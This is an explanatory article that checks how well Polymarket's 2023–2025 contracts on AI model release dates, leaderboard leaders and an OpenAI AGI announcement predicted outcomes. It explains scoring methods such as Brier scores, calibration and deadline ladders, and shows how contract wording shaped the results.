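# How accurate were Polymarket's AI markets? Model releases, leaderboards and AGI announcements, 2023 to 2025

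## What a Polymarket price means and how to score it

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 contracts that settled there between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. The magazine Asterisk (2026) estimates that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of the trading. From 2023 to 2025, the site also listed contracts on when a company would release an AI model, which company would lead a public ranking, and whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

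Many people who never trade read these prices as forecasts. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, said in January 2026 that its titles would carry the site's odds (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). The same set of prices can look excellent or mediocre when checked against events, depending on the score used and the day the prices come from.

### From price to probability

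Every contract comes as a pair of shares, Yes and No. A trader can always exchange one dollar (in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar) for one share of each. When the contract settles, the winning share pays a dollar and the losing share pays nothing. The two prices therefore add up to roughly a dollar. For example, a Yes share at 60 cents is equivalent to a No share at 40 cents (Qin and Yang 2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database*). Traders deal with one another, not with a bookmaker. Written resolution criteria define what counts as Yes, and the UMA oracle, a system of proposals and votes, settles the result.

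Suppose Yes costs 30 cents and a trader believes the event has a 40% chance. A Yes share is worth 40 cents to her on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 20% buys No at 70 cents, which pushes the price of Yes down. The price at which these pressures balance is the implied probability. Fan and colleagues point out that this interpretation is exact only if traders are indifferent to risk and ignore the time value of money. Real traders care about both. A No share bought at 97 cents with a deadline a year away earns only three cents for a year's wait. Traders have little reason to tie up cash for that return, so Yes shares in an unlikely event can stay a few cents too expensive.

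The displayed percentage is also less precise than it looks. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed 66% for a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3. Buying No was equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the displayed figure was the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. For a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion, the page showed 7%, but nobody could trade at that price, since Yes cost 11.1 cents to buy and sold for 3.2.

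### The AI contracts and the money in them

Ranking questions drew the largest sums. PolymarketScan's copy of Polymarket's data lists nine contracts on the question *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*, with $31.1 million of trading while they were still open. Polymarket also ran monthly versions. The November 2025 version had 15 contracts and $7.5 million of trading, according to the tracking site Accrue, and was settled using Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A question on the best coding model at the end of 2025, which used the LiveBench leaderboard instead, had 18 contracts and, according to Accrue, $4.4 million of trading.

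Contracts on release dates came next. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a separate contract for each deadline. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, shows about $3 million and 1,481 traders for a release by August 10, 2025, and about $2 million and 2,508 traders for July 31. The contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2025 was far smaller, with $358,000 and 1,000 traders by Struct's count. Polymarket also had novelty contracts, such as one that resolved Yes only if none of several AI milestones occurred in 2025, including, according to Struct, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

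These totals are rough. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, put trading across all AI prediction markets at around $20 million for August 2025. Asterisk found only $25 million on "top model" questions at Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi between January 2024 and March 2026, which is less than PolymarketScan shows for a single question. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. Some researchers value each traded share at its one-dollar face value and others at the price the buyer paid, so a share bought for two cents can count as a dollar or as two cents. This matters for ranking questions because much of the trading is in candidates with little chance of winning. For November 2025, the contract on the French company Mistral, which ended at zero, accounted for $2.7 million of the $7.5 million total.

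### Calibration, the Brier score and the horizon

Prices are calibrated if contracts resolve Yes about as often as their prices imply, so about 30% of contracts priced at 30% should resolve Yes. Calibration alone is a weak test. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) uses the example of a sports market that gives every team a 50% chance, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict the winner.

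The Brier score adds what calibration leaves out. It is the average squared gap between the price *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

If ten contracts trade at 30% and three resolve Yes, the prices are perfectly calibrated. The squared error is 0.49 for each Yes and 0.09 for each No, so the Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. If the three that resolved Yes had traded at 80% and the other seven at 10%, the score would have been 0.019. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

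That 0.25 is often the wrong baseline. A forecaster who knows only the overall share of Yes outcomes, and quotes it every time, scores that share multiplied by the share of No outcomes. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the same as the calibrated prices scored, so those prices held no information about which contracts would win. The problem is worse for ranking questions. With fifteen contracts and one winner, someone who knows nothing about AI can score 0.062 by giving every company a one-in-fifteen chance. *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, approvingly quotes Alex McCullough, a data scientist who tracks Polymarket's accuracy, calling any score below 0.1 "great". His platform-wide figure was 0.0581 across some 90,000 predictions, twelve hours ahead. It is hard to say how much of that is skill without knowing what an uninformed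 forecaster would have scored on the same predictions.

Twelve hours is also very late. Prices move towards 0 or 1 as news arrives, so sampling the price later can improve the score. In Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, the Brier score for film awards fell from about 0.164 to 0.130 as resolution approached. An analyst who has already seen the results could therefore choose the horizon that makes the market look most accurate.

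For release dates, it also matters whether the horizon is counted back from the outcome or from the deadline. Suppose a contract has a December deadline and the model comes out in August. One month before the outcome is July, a date nobody could have chosen at the time, and one month before the deadline is November, when the question has already been settled. Counting from the deadline, or from a calendar date set in advance, avoids hindsight. Some contracts will also have no price at a long horizon because they had not yet opened, and the ones that had opened are not a random sample of all the contracts.

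One amateur study shows how these choices combine. In April 2026, a prediction-market newsletter writer collected 7,661 resolved Polymarket contracts and calculated a Brier score of 0.025 one day before resolution and 0.042 thirty days before. Only about 2,000 of the contracts had price histories good enough to use at fixed horizons. About three-quarters of those with tracked prices were between 0 and 5%, and very few were in the middle of the range. Only 29 contracts were between 65% and 75%, and 96.5% of them resolved Yes. According to the writer's post, the study excluded questions with several possible winners, but according to the companion website, it included them and treated each candidate as a separate Yes/No contract. If the website is right, many obvious losers helped produce the low scores.

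### Why 90% accuracy can mean little

In March 2025, Polymarket used a simpler measure to report 90.4% accuracy one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. The figures came from McCullough's dashboard. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reports that accuracy rose to 94% four hours before the event, and that McCullough excluded extreme probabilities before calculating accuracy.

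Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the Yes/No contracts that settled by September 2026 resolved No. Somebody who priced them all at ten cents would have been 74% accurate and would have missed every event that occurred. The 90.4% beats that baseline, so the prices held some information, but the margin is much smaller than the headline figure suggests. The baseline is higher on a 15-company ranking question, where pricing every company below 50 cents gets 14 of 15 contracts right, or 93%. McCullough himself, in an interview that CoinDesk cites, explained that long-range contracts look more accurate because so many of their outcomes are plainly unlikely.

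Fan and colleagues propose recall as the remedy. Recall is the share of contracts resolving Yes that were priced at 50 cents or more at a given time beforehand. Their main example is the American strike on Iran of February 28, 2026. One week earlier, 25 contracts were trading, each on whether a strike would happen by a particular date (a deadline ladder). Seven expired before the strike and resolved No, and all seven had been priced below 50 cents. The other 18 resolved Yes, but only eight had been priced above 50 cents. Accuracy was therefore 15 out of 25 (60%), and recall was 8 out of 18 (44%).

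Across a larger set of geopolitical events with no announced date, recall one day before the first news report was 56%. It was 100% for 51 central bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance. A model release falls between the two, because the company may know the date while the public does not.

Recall also has flaws. A market that priced everything at 90 cents would score 100%, so recall should be reported with a measure of false alarms, the share of high-priced contracts whose events didn't happen. Recall also counts a well-calibrated 30% price as a miss whenever the event happens, even though events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. It measures how much warning a reader would have had, but calibration is needed to judge whether the price was reasonable.

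### The closest evidence on AI: the Tech category

No published calibration study appears to cover AI contracts alone. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the broadest recent study of calibration by subject and time horizon, uses 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fits a curve relating prices to outcomes, with a slope of 1 when prices are calibrated and above 1 when they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month out. If there were no other bias, a slope of 1.32 would mean that a contract priced at 20% had a true chance of about 14%. Polymarket prices also tend to be too close to 50% at long horizons in politics, sport and cryptocurrency, the only subjects Le could compare there. Le gives no estimate for the leftover group that includes technology launches and makes up 42.5% of Polymarket's contracts.

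An unsigned 2026 analysis, *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, covers technology contracts separately, excluding prices below 10% and above 90%. Day-ahead prices were on the right side of 50 cents for 81.7% of 62 stand-alone technology contracts and 72.3% of 115 from questions with several candidates. With so few contracts, the margin of error is eight to ten percentage points either way.

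Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, use much more data to look for the favourite-longshot bias, a pattern familiar from horse racing in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely outcomes slightly too little. For every purchase from November 2022 to March 2026 in a contract that had resolved, they calculated the percentage return the buyer would have earned by holding the share until resolution. Their Tech category contains 3,656 resolved contracts, on which buyers spent $260.2 million, about 1.1% of all the money in the sample.

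| Tech purchases | Return, each contract weighted equally | Return, all money pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 cents | −20.7% (95% interval −35.7 to −5.6) | −18.9% (−42.3 to +4.5) |
| 90 cents or more | +0.8% (+0.5 to +1.2) | +0.8% (+0.2 to +1.5) |

When contracts are weighted equally, the bias appears as a loss on cheap shares and a gain on expensive ones. When they are weighted by money traded, the loss on cheap shares is about as large, but its interval includes zero because a few heavily traded contracts can swing the total. The gain on expensive shares holds under both methods. The choice of weighting can also turn a loss into a gain. Across the whole platform, cheap purchases lost 6.3% with contracts weighted equally, but gained 4.1% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts by event and weighted the events equally. Questions with many contracts had pulled the average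 down, and AI ranking questions have nine to eighteen contracts each.

A 20.7% loss corresponds to a small error in probability. If every purchase had been at five cents, those shares would have won about 4% of the time instead of 5%. Qin and Yang compared average payouts with prices across the whole platform and found the familiar pattern of overpriced longshots, but the gap between price and average payout was less than one cent in every tenth of the price range.

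The Tech result mildly suggests that a very low price on an AI contract, such as four cents for a spectacular announcement, is more likely to be too high than too low. It doesn't support much beyond that. Tech includes questions unrelated to model releases or rankings, such as Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?*, on the return of a chipmaker's chief executive, and the AI contracts could be better or worse than the rest of the category. The cheap purchases include No shares as well as Yes shares, so part of the loss may come from people who bet against near-certain events. The average combines purchases made a year ahead with purchases made an hour ahead, so it can't test prices at any fixed horizon. The returns in the table also leave out every purchase between 10 and 90 cents, where a release date is in real doubt and a reader most needs to know whether the price is reliable.

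## Release-date markets: were they priced too early?

Critics often complain that traders in release-date contracts expect AI models sooner than they arrive. Powerdrill's *Grok 5 released by?*, a blog post that also advertises the company's forecasting tool, dismisses bets on xAI launching Grok 5 before December 2025 as "pure hopium". Grok 5 wasn't released in 2025, but that alone doesn't show that the contracts were overpriced, because a contract that costs five cents should resolve No about 95% of the time.

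The fair test is to take every release contract still open at a fixed time before its deadline, say one month, and compare the average Yes price at that time with the share that resolved Yes. If the prices average 45 cents and only 30% resolve Yes, traders expected the models too soon. Anyone could run this test on AI releases, because Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain. Until someone does, readers have only the prices quoted in news reports and on tracking sites. Those are too few to show whether traders generally expected releases too soon, and they don't lean consistently towards early dates.

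### Reading a deadline ladder as one forecast

A contract on a release by August 31 combines two questions: whether the model will come at all, and when. A deadline ladder can separate them. A model that is out by June 30 is also out by August 31, so prices should never fall as the deadline gets later, and together they trace the chance of release by each date. Fan and colleagues write this chance as

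F(d) = π × G(d)

where π is the chance of the event by the last deadline on the ladder, and G(d) is the chance that it comes by date d if it comes at all. One week before the American strike on Iran, the contract for February 28 cost 20 cents and the one for December 31 cost 75. Traders therefore saw a 75% chance of a strike within the year and, if there was one, a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come by the end of February.

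Take a hypothetical model with Yes prices of 40 cents for June 30, 70 cents for August 31 and 95 cents for December 31. Here π is 0.95, and G is 0.42 for June 30 and 0.74 for August 31. The date by which traders saw an even chance of release, the implied median, lies between those two deadlines. Finding it requires an assumption about the days in between, and Fan and colleagues assume a constant daily chance for as long as the event hasn't happened. The chance of *no* release halves from 60% to 30% over the 62 days from June 30 to August 31. After x days it is 0.60 × 0.5^(x/62), which reaches 50% at about 16 days, so the implied median is July 16. (Leaving aside the 5% chance of no release by December moves it to July 12.)

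Suppose the model comes out on August 7. The median date was three weeks too early, but the mean Brier score is still good at 0.084, the average of squared errors of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025. Comparing the average price with the share of contracts that resolved Yes doesn't reveal the problem either. The three prices average 68.3 cents, and two of the three contracts, or 66.7%, resolved Yes. These figures are close because the June contract was priced too high and the two later ones were priced below the dollar they paid, so the errors nearly cancel out.

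This one ladder also doesn't prove that the traders were wrong. Their prices implied a 39% chance of a release after August 7, and a good median should turn out too early about half the time. If the traders were biased, releases across many ladders would fall after the implied median much more often than before it. Even six late releases out of seven wouldn't be conclusive, since luck alone would produce at least that many about 6% of the time.

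Counting contracts instead of releases makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one launch settles every open contract on that model's release date. At prices around 50 cents, distinguishing a ten-point bias from chance would take roughly 100 independent events. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a machine-learning paper with a side study of 178 resolved Polymarket contracts, concludes that its sample is too small to establish that cheap contracts were overpriced. Prices on the 160 contracts at or below 55 cents implied 60 Yes outcomes, and 50 occurred.

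### What counts as a release

A company can announce a model, let selected customers try it, open a waitlist and only later give everyone access. Polymarket's rules define which of these steps counts as a release. For GPT-5, the rule reproduced by Struct required that the general public have access, which could be through an open beta or an open rolling waitlist. A closed beta didn't count. The product also had to be named GPT-5 or be recognised as the successor to GPT-4, which excluded anything labelled GPT-4.5.

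Other contracts defined a release differently. Accrue's *OpenAI browser by October 31?* shows that access in a single country was enough for OpenAI's web browser, provided it was a standalone application and not an extension. A question about OpenAI's next "frontier model" excluded cheaper and specialised versions, such as GPT-5 mini, according to Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?*. Struct shows that one 2026 contract on DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, excluded experimental and preview releases, so a trader who correctly predicted the day a preview appeared could still lose.

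The wording could also be careless. According to the text on Struct, the contract on xAI's Grok 4 required a public announcement "by Anthropic", a rival company, to resolve Yes. The phrase was presumably left over from another contract.

Staged launches make the choice of date matter more. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A day later it began giving access to business customers and to individuals on plans costing $100 or $200 a month (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Under the GPT-5 rule, September 3 would probably have counted as private access. The rule doesn't specify whether "the general public" includes people who must pay $100 a month, so it's unclear whether September 4 would have qualified.

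### The record from 2025

The table shows deadline contracts for seven products. The deadlines come mainly from two tracking sites, Struct and Orrery, in pages such as Orrery's *Will GPT-5 be released by May 31?*. The browser prices come from Polyguana's *OpenAI browser in 2025?* and a news article, *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* (2025), which also gives the August price for GPT-5. PolymarketScan's *Grok 5 released by...?* gives the Grok 5 price.

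| Product | Deadlines missed | Deadlines met | Release | Yes prices beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | May 31, June 30, July 31, August 5 | August 10, August 31 | August 7, 2025 | May 31: under 1% in the final week. August 10: 75% in launch week |
| OpenAI browser | July 31, August 31 | October 24, October 31, December 31 | October 21, 2025 | December 31: 74% in early August, 48.5% on September 22, 71% on October 20 |
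| Gemini 3.0 (Google) | August 31, October 15 | November 30 | November 18, 2025 | None found |
| Grok 4 | None | December 31 | July 2025 | None found |
| Grok 5 | December 31 | None | Not in 2025 | December 31: 0.2%, undated |
| DeepSeek R2 | April 30, June 30 | None | Not in 2025 | None found |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 30 | None | Not in 2025 | None found |

Seven of these 19 contracts resolved Yes, or 37%. The list is incomplete, since Gemini 3.0 alone had eight release-date contracts with $16.4 million of trading, according to Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?*. The 12 missed deadlines would suggest that traders were too hopeful only if Yes prices had been high at the same length of time before each deadline, and most of those prices are missing. Trading volume can't fill that gap, because every buyer of Yes needs someone to take the other side. Struct shows $872,000 traded on whether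 GPT-5 would be released by August 5, and it launched two days after that deadline.

The dated prices give mixed evidence on whether traders expected releases too early. By the last week of May, traders gave GPT-5 almost no chance of release that month. In launch week they put 75% on a release by August 10. If the chance of release was the same each day, that price implies a median release date of August 7 or 8, and the model came out on August 7. The last median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 12 (*When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?*, 2024).

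In early August, the market priced the chance that OpenAI would release its browser by the end of the year at 74%. If the daily chance of release was constant, that price implies a median release date of about October 20, and OpenAI released the browser on October 21. Much of that accuracy was luck, because the estimate uses one price and one daily chance to cover five months. By September 22 the traders had become too pessimistic. The price had dropped to 48.5%, which puts the median after the end of the year, more than two months later than the actual launch.

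These prices are also a biased sample. News sites tend to report a release price when it jumps, often because a launch is near, which makes the market look more accurate. Choosing models known for delays, such as Grok 5, would bias the sample the other way. A sound study would fix its list of models and its dates before looking at outcomes.

In questions that list individual days, each price gives the chance of one date directly, but the trading totals and price changes that Accrue lists don't show whether anyone knew the date in advance. Of the $13.5 million traded across 18 such contracts for Gemini 3.0, $9.3 million was on the contract for November 18, the winning date. In the question about OpenAI's frontier model, $9.2 million of $10.1 million was on the contract for December 11, the day GPT-5.2 came out. These totals run until settlement, so they include trades made once the launch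 was obvious. The price changes can't be used to work out earlier prices, because one losing December contract has a rise of 2.8 cents next to a final price of zero.

### Whether and when in geopolitical markets

The best evidence on how well Polymarket ladders predict dates comes from 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts, none of them about AI. Fan and colleagues measured how much the prices on these ladders improved on simple baselines. Prices added 0.25 bits of information per ladder per day about whether an event would happen, compared with a baseline of how often comparable events had happened. One bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. Prices added only 0.04 bits about when the event would happen, compared with a baseline that spread the market's own π over the remaining days at a constant daily chance.

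About one eighth of the information in the prices was therefore about timing, and the margin of error for that part includes zero. Nearly all of the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. When π was below 20%, prices were a worse guide to the date than the baseline.

Fan and colleagues also compared implied dates with actual ones for 50 events whose ladders had at least two deadlines trading the day before. They took the implied date to be the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more. Forty-two events had such a deadline, and it fell a median of 18 days after the event. Only 11 of the 42 implied dates were within three days of the actual date.

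The method makes lateness almost inevitable, even though the result looks like the reverse of the complaint about AI releases. A forecast made the day before an event can be at most a day too early, but it can be months too late. The sample also includes only events that happened, and using listed deadlines instead of an interpolated median makes the implied date even later. Longer before the events, traders sometimes expected them too soon. Of 180 contracts that expired in the 90 days before these events, 35 had closed at 50 cents or more on some earlier day. A contract on a strike on Iran by January 31 reached 78 cents in mid-January, but no strike happened by that date.

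It is unclear how far these results apply to AI companies, which choose their launch dates and often hint at them beforehand. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for diplomatic talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for military strikes. A product launch is arguably more like a planned meeting than a surprise strike.

In any ladder, the first contract with a deadline at least seven days away can overstate the chance that an event will happen within a week, because its price also includes the chance that the event happens after the week ends but before the deadline. When Fan and colleagues treated 50% as a warning, 24.1% of the warnings from that single contract were right, compared with 44.5% of those from the whole ladder. But the whole ladder gave warnings for only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract.

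### Why traders might expect models too soon

Executives' hints are the most plausible cause. A hint usually describes a plan, and launch plans can slip. Axios reports, for example, that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests. But hints can also be right. GPT-5 arrived within days of a market rise that *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* attributes to press leaks and to a podcast appearance and online comments by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

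Leaks could cause early pricing if traders assume that a model is about to launch because its name or a test version has leaked. Such leaks show only that the company is working on the model. Purchases by people who know the launch date instead move the price towards the truth. The GPT-5 article mentions speculation that insiders were behind large purchases by new accounts, and Gizmodo reports that one pseudonymous trader won over $150,000 betting on the exact day Gemini 3.0 would launch.

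Some forecasts extend a company's past schedule. The market summary *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?* notes that DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December 2024, and concludes that V4 would "naturally arrive between June and August 2025". Two releases are little evidence of a schedule, and V4 didn't come out in 2025.

The overpricing of cheap Tech shares described earlier probably matters less, because it is too small to move an implied median by weeks. Le's finding that prices long before resolution are too close to 50% in several other subjects could matter more if it also holds for technology. Shares in early deadlines, which are usually unlikely to be met, would then cost too much, and shares in later ones, which are usually likely to be met, would cost too little. Looking only at the early deadlines would suggest that traders expected models too soon, when they would actually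 have been underconfident in both directions.

### GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 in 2026

A hint about the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misled traders, though the market later recovered. On March 24, 2026, Altman said the launch was "a few weeks away". According to Argus Report, most traders took this to mean April 14, but the model wasn't released that day. The site gives no price for April 14, so the size of the mistake is unknown. It also records an official announcement on April 16, a week before the model came out, so its dates may be unreliable.

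Just after the missed date, Argus Report gave prices of 78% for release by April 30 and 95% for release by June 30. Assuming the same chance of release each day, those prices imply a median release date of about April 22. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) gives prices from about April 16 of 64% for release by April 23 and 89% for release by April 30, which imply a median of April 20 or 21. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. By then the April 23 contract had risen to 93%, after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

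Miller's follow-up, *What is the Market Reaction to the GPT-5.5 Release Announcement?* (2026), gives the price a week earlier as 84% instead of 64%. The two articles appeared two days apart, so they may refer to different days. Either figure puts the median within about three days of the launch, so any early bias was small a week ahead, although the missed April 14 date suggests it may have been larger in March.

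DeepSeek V4 fits the complaint better. The market for a release by March 31 drew $742,000 of trading, according to Struct, and the price for a release by April 15 was 61.5% at one point. Both deadlines passed without a release. *DeepSeek's New AI Model Challenges Anthropic's Market Position* (Miller, 2026) reported on April 24 that the company had launched its new flagship. Traders had probably expected it too soon, but the 61.5% price is undated, so it can't be compared with the GPT-5.5 prices at the same horizon.

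## Leaderboard and AGI-announcement markets: what the wording measured

A release contract settles when a product appears. Polymarket's "best AI model" contracts settled on a company's place in one public ranking at noon on one day, and its AGI contracts settled on what OpenAI announced about its own work. Prices could therefore forecast these outcomes well and still be a poor guide to which company had the best model or whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

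### The rule for "best AI model"

The August 2025 rule, reproduced on Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, is typical. The winner was the company whose model had the highest score on Chatbot Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on August 31, so a company could lead for the first thirty days of the month and still lose. The score reflects which answers users prefer and leaves out cost, speed and performance on long tasks.

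The rule switched off style control, which estimates how much a model gains in votes from longer answers and heavier formatting, then removes that advantage from its score. Ties were broken alphabetically, so Google would beat xAI, and Anthropic would beat both.

Polymarket also ran versions with style control on. Google won these in September, November and December 2025, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* and its November and December counterparts. They drew less money. In November, $924,000 went into the version with style control on and $7.5 million into the version with it off. By then the leaderboard had style control on by default, so most of the money depended on scores that visitors wouldn't see first. The rule that Struct reproduces for Google's contract in the much larger year-end market doesn't mention style control.

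The January 2026 rule still compared scores, as Accrue shows. Later in 2026, Polymarket gave rank priority over score. Chatbot Arena has calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models ahead of it by more than the margin of error, so several models can share first place. On Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025) described Google and OpenAI as tied for first when it opened, and its rules called for joint winners if companies were tied at the end of the year.

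Under that definition, the model with the highest score always ranks first, alone or tied. Resolving a market by rank therefore gives the same winner as resolving it by score, as long as score breaks ties in rank. The results can differ only if something else, such as alphabetical order, breaks a tie.

### How GPT-5's launch moved the August contract

Shortly before OpenAI presented GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, traders gave the company a 75% chance of leading at the end of the month. Within an hour the price fell to 14%. Marcus's *GPT-5*, a critical essay published soon after the launch, treated the drop as a sign of disappointment with the model. The panel on the podcast *Moonshots EP 186* (2025) interpreted a similar reversal as a bet that Google was about to launch a new model.

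The contract's wording is a simpler explanation. According to the podcast's summary, GPT-5 entered the text leaderboard in first place. But a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* pointed out that, with style control off, Google's existing Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 1471 points to 1462. Another commenter noted that Google's price had jumped from about 25% to about 80%. The remaining 20% covered the chance that GPT-5's score would improve or another model would take the lead by August 31.

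A nine-point gap on the arena's scale means that users would prefer Gemini's answer only slightly more often than not, about 51.3% of the time. The price swing is therefore very weak evidence of how much better either model was.

Google won, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*. Traders had responded sensibly to the new scores, but 24 days before the deadline they had favoured the wrong company by three to one. Some people still made money on OpenAI's losing contract. One trader on Accrue's list bought Yes at an average of 18.3 cents and made $52,000, so they must have sold before the contract became worthless.

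### Month-end results in 2025

| Month | Winner | Did the lead change? | Price further ahead | Price in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google | No | Google 83% on January 3 | None found |
| February | xAI | Yes | OpenAI 20% on January 30 | OpenAI 15.5% one day before |
| May | Google | Unclear | None found | Google about 93% one week before |
| August | Google | Probably not | OpenAI 75%, Google about 25%, just before GPT-5's launch | None found |
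| September to November | Google each month | No | None found | None found |
| December (year-end question) | Google | No | Google 36%, OpenAI 33% in early January | Google 99.9% just before settlement |

The January prices come from a post by Mousterou (2025), who also lists OpenAI at 13% and no other company above 2%. The settlement of Manifold's *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* indicates that Google led throughout the month. The May figure is an estimate based on Orrery's *Will Google have the top AI model on May 31?*, which shows a final price of 100% and a rise of 7.4 points over the last seven days. The September result comes from the version with style control on. The October result comes from Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*

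March, April, June and July are missing, and they cover at least part of another change of leader. xAI led at the end of February, but Google was back in first place by May 27, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025).

The simple rule of picking the current leader would have been right for most of the months in the table (January, September to December, and probably August). Traders deserve credit only for improving on that rule. In January, they gave the current leader an 83% chance, and it stayed in front. Just before GPT-5's launch, they did worse than the rule because they expected a change that didn't happen.

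February is the clearest test of whether traders could foresee a new leader, but the surviving prices are inconclusive. Polyguana's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on February 28?* gives prices only for OpenAI, which lost. A 20% price for OpenAI doesn't show whether traders expected xAI to win or Google to keep the lead. Polyguana bases its summary, "The crowd called it", on a 99.95% price for No just before settlement. One day earlier, the price of No was 84.5%.

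The race looked open in early January, when the year-end market priced Google at 36%, barely ahead of OpenAI at 33%, with xAI at 12% and Anthropic at 10%. Those prices were reasonable if the race really was open, but they were little indication that Google would finish the year in the lead.

### How losing companies improve the score

Suppose ten companies are in the running. The favourite is priced at 80 cents, the second at 15 cents, and the other eight share the last five cents. If the favourite wins, the mean Brier score is

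(0.20² + 0.15² + 8 × 0.00625²) / 10 = 0.006

If the second company wins, it is

(0.80² + 0.85² + 8 × 0.00625²) / 10 = 0.136

Even the second result looks good compared with the 0.25 for always answering 50%, because eight of the ten contracts in the average are outsiders that add almost nothing to the total error. With only the two leading contracts, the scores would be 0.031 and 0.681.

The same thing happens with the August prices. Just before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI stood at 75% and Google at about 25%, leaving almost nothing for the other ten contracts. Google won, so the squared errors on the two main contracts were 0.5625 each, and the mean over all 12 was 0.094. That is below the 0.1 that McCullough calls "great". But giving each company a one-in-twelve chance, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have scored better, at 0.076.

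In early January, prices in the year-end market scored about 0.061, better than the 0.099 from giving all nine companies the same chance. This assumes that the 9% not placed on the four leading companies was spread evenly over the other five contracts.

Placeholder contracts can lower the mean score further. Accrue lists 23 contracts for October 2025, but only 12 had any trading. The rest were reserved for "Company A" to "Company J" and "Other". An analyst who gave these a price of zero and included them would cut the mean score almost in half without changing the forecast. It is safer to add up the squared errors within each question and count each question once.

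Weighting contracts by trading volume doesn't solve the problem, because other hopeless candidates besides Mistral attracted heavy trading. For the year-end question, PolymarketScan shows $8.7 million in trading on Microsoft and $4.2 million on Google, the winner. Tencent's contract drew $4.1 million, although every December price recorded in Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?* was 0.05%. In January 2026, the Chinese company Meituan accounted for $7.5 million of the $29.0 million traded and also lost.

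### Can the ranking itself be distorted?

Critics of Chatbot Arena have argued that large companies can test many private versions of a model and publish only the strongest. Researchers have shown that coordinated voting could move a model up or down, and that voters may reward a pleasing answer over a correct one. LMArena, which runs the ranking, has replied that any company can submit models for testing before release, and it disputes the critics' estimates of how much such testing helps.

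Luck alone could affect the top of the leaderboard. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and each measured score has a typical error of five points, the highest-scoring one will appear about eight points better than it really is. That is nearly the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh votes would remove that advantage.

A contract pays out on the ranking as displayed, so its price can be accurate even if the ranking is distorted. But a distorted ranking misleads people who read an 80% price as an 80% chance that Google has the best model.

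### Contracts on an AGI announcement

The 2025 AGI contract resolved Yes only if OpenAI or an official representative announced by December 31 that it had created AGI. According to Struct, the main source was official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting would also count. The rule didn't define AGI, so an announcement based on a lenient definition could have resolved the contract Yes. If OpenAI had built a system that most experts accepted as AGI but hadn't announced it, the contract would have resolved No.

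General optimism about AGI wasn't enough to satisfy the contract. Marcus notes that in January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", but Altman was not claiming that OpenAI had built it. The contract's last trades were at 0.1 cents.

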